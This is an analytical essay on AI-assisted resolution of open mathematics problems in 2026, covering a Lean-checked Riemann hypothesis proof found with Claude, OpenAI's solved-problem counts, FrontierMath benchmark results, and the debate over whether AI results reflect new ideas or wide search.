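Most parts of the proof were old. The sequence of fields comes from work by Golod and Shafarevich, and the counting argument resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Other mathematicians had already used similar sequences to design codes and pack spheres. Using number fields against the conjecture was not entirely new either. The model's written reasoning includes the remark that an enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples." The model then produced the proof in one attempt, and people used OpenAI's Codex to improve the writing. Known tools allowed a better proof.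 The model balanced the number of primes against the size of the fields, which a published theorem by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna would have made unnecessary. After reading the proof, the mathematician Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough.

People had the tools to find a counterexample earlier, but most experts believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. According to Scientific American, even the few who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to attempt such a tedious construction without some early sign that it would work. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told the magazine that AI systems have an edge because they can try all known methods and also "play for longer and in more treacherous waters." The need for persistence therefore partly explains why nobody did this earlier. But believing the conjecture was also much like assuming that a plus sign in a matchstick puzzle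 has to stay where it is, and in the puzzle experiments, overcoming such an assumption counts as the insight.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. This was an accidental hint test. The researchers solved a problem of similar standing within days of having the idea, so the idea had been the main obstacle, at least for people.

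### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is the conjecture that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeta function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. On October 6, OpenAI published a 199-page proof that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

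Six weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to that account, Alpöge had the plan to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge, making what Alpöge counts as tens of surprising contributions.

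Alpöge describes one of them. In the 1960s, Stepanov found a way to prove an easier relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method counts how many times a root repeats, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which mimics one repetition. Claude proposed that a sum over numbers up to X needs a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand. Theta lifts were a known tool, but a chain whose length grows with the problem astonished Alpöge, who expected it to astonish other mathematicians too.

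People and models from more than one company supplied ideas. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16. The account comes from an Anthropic employee, and outsiders find it hard to divide the credit. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, writes that he does not know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but he suspects both contributed.

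The proof's size probably overstates the labor needed to prove its theorems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and written versions of more than 250,000 pages. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the rewrite's length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. The original and the compact edition both passed every check, though the compact edition is about 220 times shorter.

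Written length is therefore a poor measure of the work a result needs. Under the constant-hazard formula, a writer with a 50% chance of completing 17 million lines without a mistake makes about one mistake per 25 million lines. If the same theorem takes 76,000 lines, one mistake per 110,000 lines is enough. Claude needed neither level of reliability, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow and Claude could repair it.

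The short version is no better as a measure of discovery, since its writers started from a complete proof. It is still 76,000 lines long, even though it relies on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and assumes thirteen statements without proving them. Unlike the Jacobian counterexample, this proof seems to have needed both rare ideas and a great deal of work after them.

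### Counting solved problems

Three famous cases may not be typical. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, most of them by AI-assisted work. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found that they also made up about a fifth (78 of 372) of the collection that OpenAI released on October 6. These shares are evidence against one version of the view that AI succeeds by searching. A counterexample is a single object, so a system might find one by generating candidates until one works. If AI were mainly good at that, counterexamples should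 be unusually common among its results.

In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, written for a benchmark of unsolved problems, the mathematician Dan Romik predicted that for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would be fairly short proofs, mostly of counterexamples and rare objects. The Riemann proof is neither short nor a counterexample. But the share of counterexamples among AI results is weak evidence of how much insight they needed, because a counterexample can need as much theory as the unit distance disproof did, and a general proof can be long and routine.

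A count of successes is also hard to interpret without the number of problems the systems tried. If one system solves ten problems out of ten and another solves ten out of a thousand, both have ten successes, but the second may have solved only the problems that happened to suit its methods.

OpenAI's results from August include solutions to ten major open mathematics problems by a model called Astra. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing, or $200 each. Calegari's *OpenAI, updated* (2026) passes on a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems. If the rumor is right and the failures cost as much as the successes, the company spent about $10,000 per solution.

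| Problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August (number tried is a rumor) | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, August | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September, best model | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The October figure includes partial solutions. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems it tried.

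The list djbinder used has a fixed number of problems but does not record how many attempts each received. Each attempt raises the chance that a problem is solved, so a problem that many laboratories work on at once can be solved even if every system is weak on it.

### A fixed set of unsolved problems

Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems to measure what share of unsolved math problems AI can solve. By the end of July it had 50 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, sorted by how significant a solution would be. A program can check each answer. Epoch AI runs leading models on every problem four times, with a limit of a million tokens (roughly word fragments) of output per attempt. By August, AI systems had solved three of the 50, which a discussion in the newsletter Understanding AI described as mostly the less interesting ones.

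Even with research results, someone has to decide what counts as AI's work. One problem was to find a polynomial equation with the symmetry group M23, and a team working with AI solved it in August. A team member said that sharply separating the human reasoning from the AI reasoning would be practically impossible. Epoch AI credited the solution to people, because its rule required AI to have unambiguously contributed the core ideas. Another problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Three people and Claude solved it, and Epoch AI provisionally credited AI. In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI," for solutions that people directed but would probably not have reached alone.

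The set of problems also changes. The first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI described it as moderately interesting in *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, and Brian planned to publish the solution. Epoch AI later decided that the problem was not notable enough and removed it. There may be good reasons for such decisions, but a solved problem is more likely to look easy, and removing it lowers the share that AI has solved.

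A larger limitation is that the benchmark accepts only answers that a program can check without reading a proof. This requirement rules out the most famous AI result of the year. Romik points out that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not qualify either, although a disproof would.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids this restriction by asking for proofs in Lean. Thomas Bloom selected its 68 problems from 652 that Erdős had posed or promoted and that were still open in August (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems. Erdős problems had by then become an informal test of AI (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), so systems had probably already solved some of the easier ones. The low score shows that a system able to solve some famous problems still fails on most problems that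 a specialist considers hard and interesting.

### New ideas or a very wide search?

In July, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. Bloom, describing the same pattern, said that mathematics has grown unevenly because mathematicians specialize, leaving many gaps between well-understood areas. AI had proved very good at filling those gaps, but Bloom wanted to know whether it could push the outer boundary of mathematics.

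The unit distance disproof fits this description well, and so do many later results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer comments on a favorite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The trick and two papers that developed it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be. The October result on the zeta function may be similar. Leech and colleagues report that the paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made progress on equations of fluid flow while following a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

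Others emphasize what is new. Sauer calls the two solutions "deeply creative," and in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, which people have yet to understand. The Riemann proof is the most likely exception to Epoch AI's statement. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both known, but the chain of √X lifts may be a new technique. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta, as Torres reports, that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and nobody can tell which parts are new until more people understand it.

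The dispute is partly about definitions. Someone who knows 1,000 techniques can choose three of them in about 166 million ways. If only one choice solves a problem, that choice is a rare idea by ordinary standards, even though every technique in it is old. Most human mathematics would also fail a strict test of novelty. Sauer mentions the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. A problem that needs an unusual combination of techniques is still insight-bound for people, regardless of how a machine finds that combination.

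Forecasts of future results depend on how AI produces them. If it succeeds by searching widely with known tools, its success should rise steadily with computing power, then slow as it uses up the problems that those tools can solve. People would then have to supply new tools for progress to continue. If AI can invent tools itself, each success could open up further problems, so there is less reason to expect a slowdown.

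Records of failed attempts would help show whether a result came from wide search or something closer to insight. Wide search would be the better explanation if a model tried and abandoned hundreds of approaches before each success, while settling on the decisive step early, and doing so again in fresh attempts, would favor insight. Laboratories have published very few such records. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI released prompts for only ten of its October results, along with a compressed summary of the model's attempts at each. The average successful solution took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost roughly $100 to $1,000. That seems too little computing for a blind search through millions of combinations, so the models must at least be good at guessing which tools to try. The zeta function result did not come from this standard procedure and probably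 took much more computing.

A hint test on people would show how much the choice of tools matters. Before publishing a proof, a laboratory could give specialists only a list of the known theorems used in the proof. If they completed the proof within a few weeks, choosing the tools had been the main difficulty; otherwise, the proof would contain something that the list left out. Bloom suggests a slower test of whether a method solves other problems and changes how people understand the subject. The unit distance method has solved other problems. Calegari thinks the work can only now begin for the Riemann proof.

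### How far mathematics stands for other research

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified 17 million lines of code one day after its release, before anyone could have read it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, proved the intended statement, and was accepted by several independent checking programs. People still had to check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is short and experts had already done so.

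Most research goals cannot be stated this exactly. People also chose every problem in this section, from Erdős's 1946 question to the 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model, so the results show little about whether AI can recognize a question worth asking. METR's open-ended tasks, on which models still showed poor judgment, provide more direct evidence on that.

Software security, where people can often confirm a flaw by exploiting it, shows what may happen when results are easy to check but their importance is hard to judge. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI accounted for most of the extra flaws reported in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, in 2026. But across its sources, reports of severe flaws generally rose less than reports of minor ones, and the number of flaws known to be in use by attackers grew much more slowly than the total. In some areas of mathematics,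 the number of new papers has doubled in under a year, and the analysis found the value of the extra work hard to measure.

The largest difference may be the time and money spent on a failed attempt. If the rumor about August is right, OpenAI's model failed on 49 problems for each one it solved, which was affordable at a few hundred dollars per problem. A biology laboratory with the same success rate that needed a week to test each idea would make about one discovery a year.
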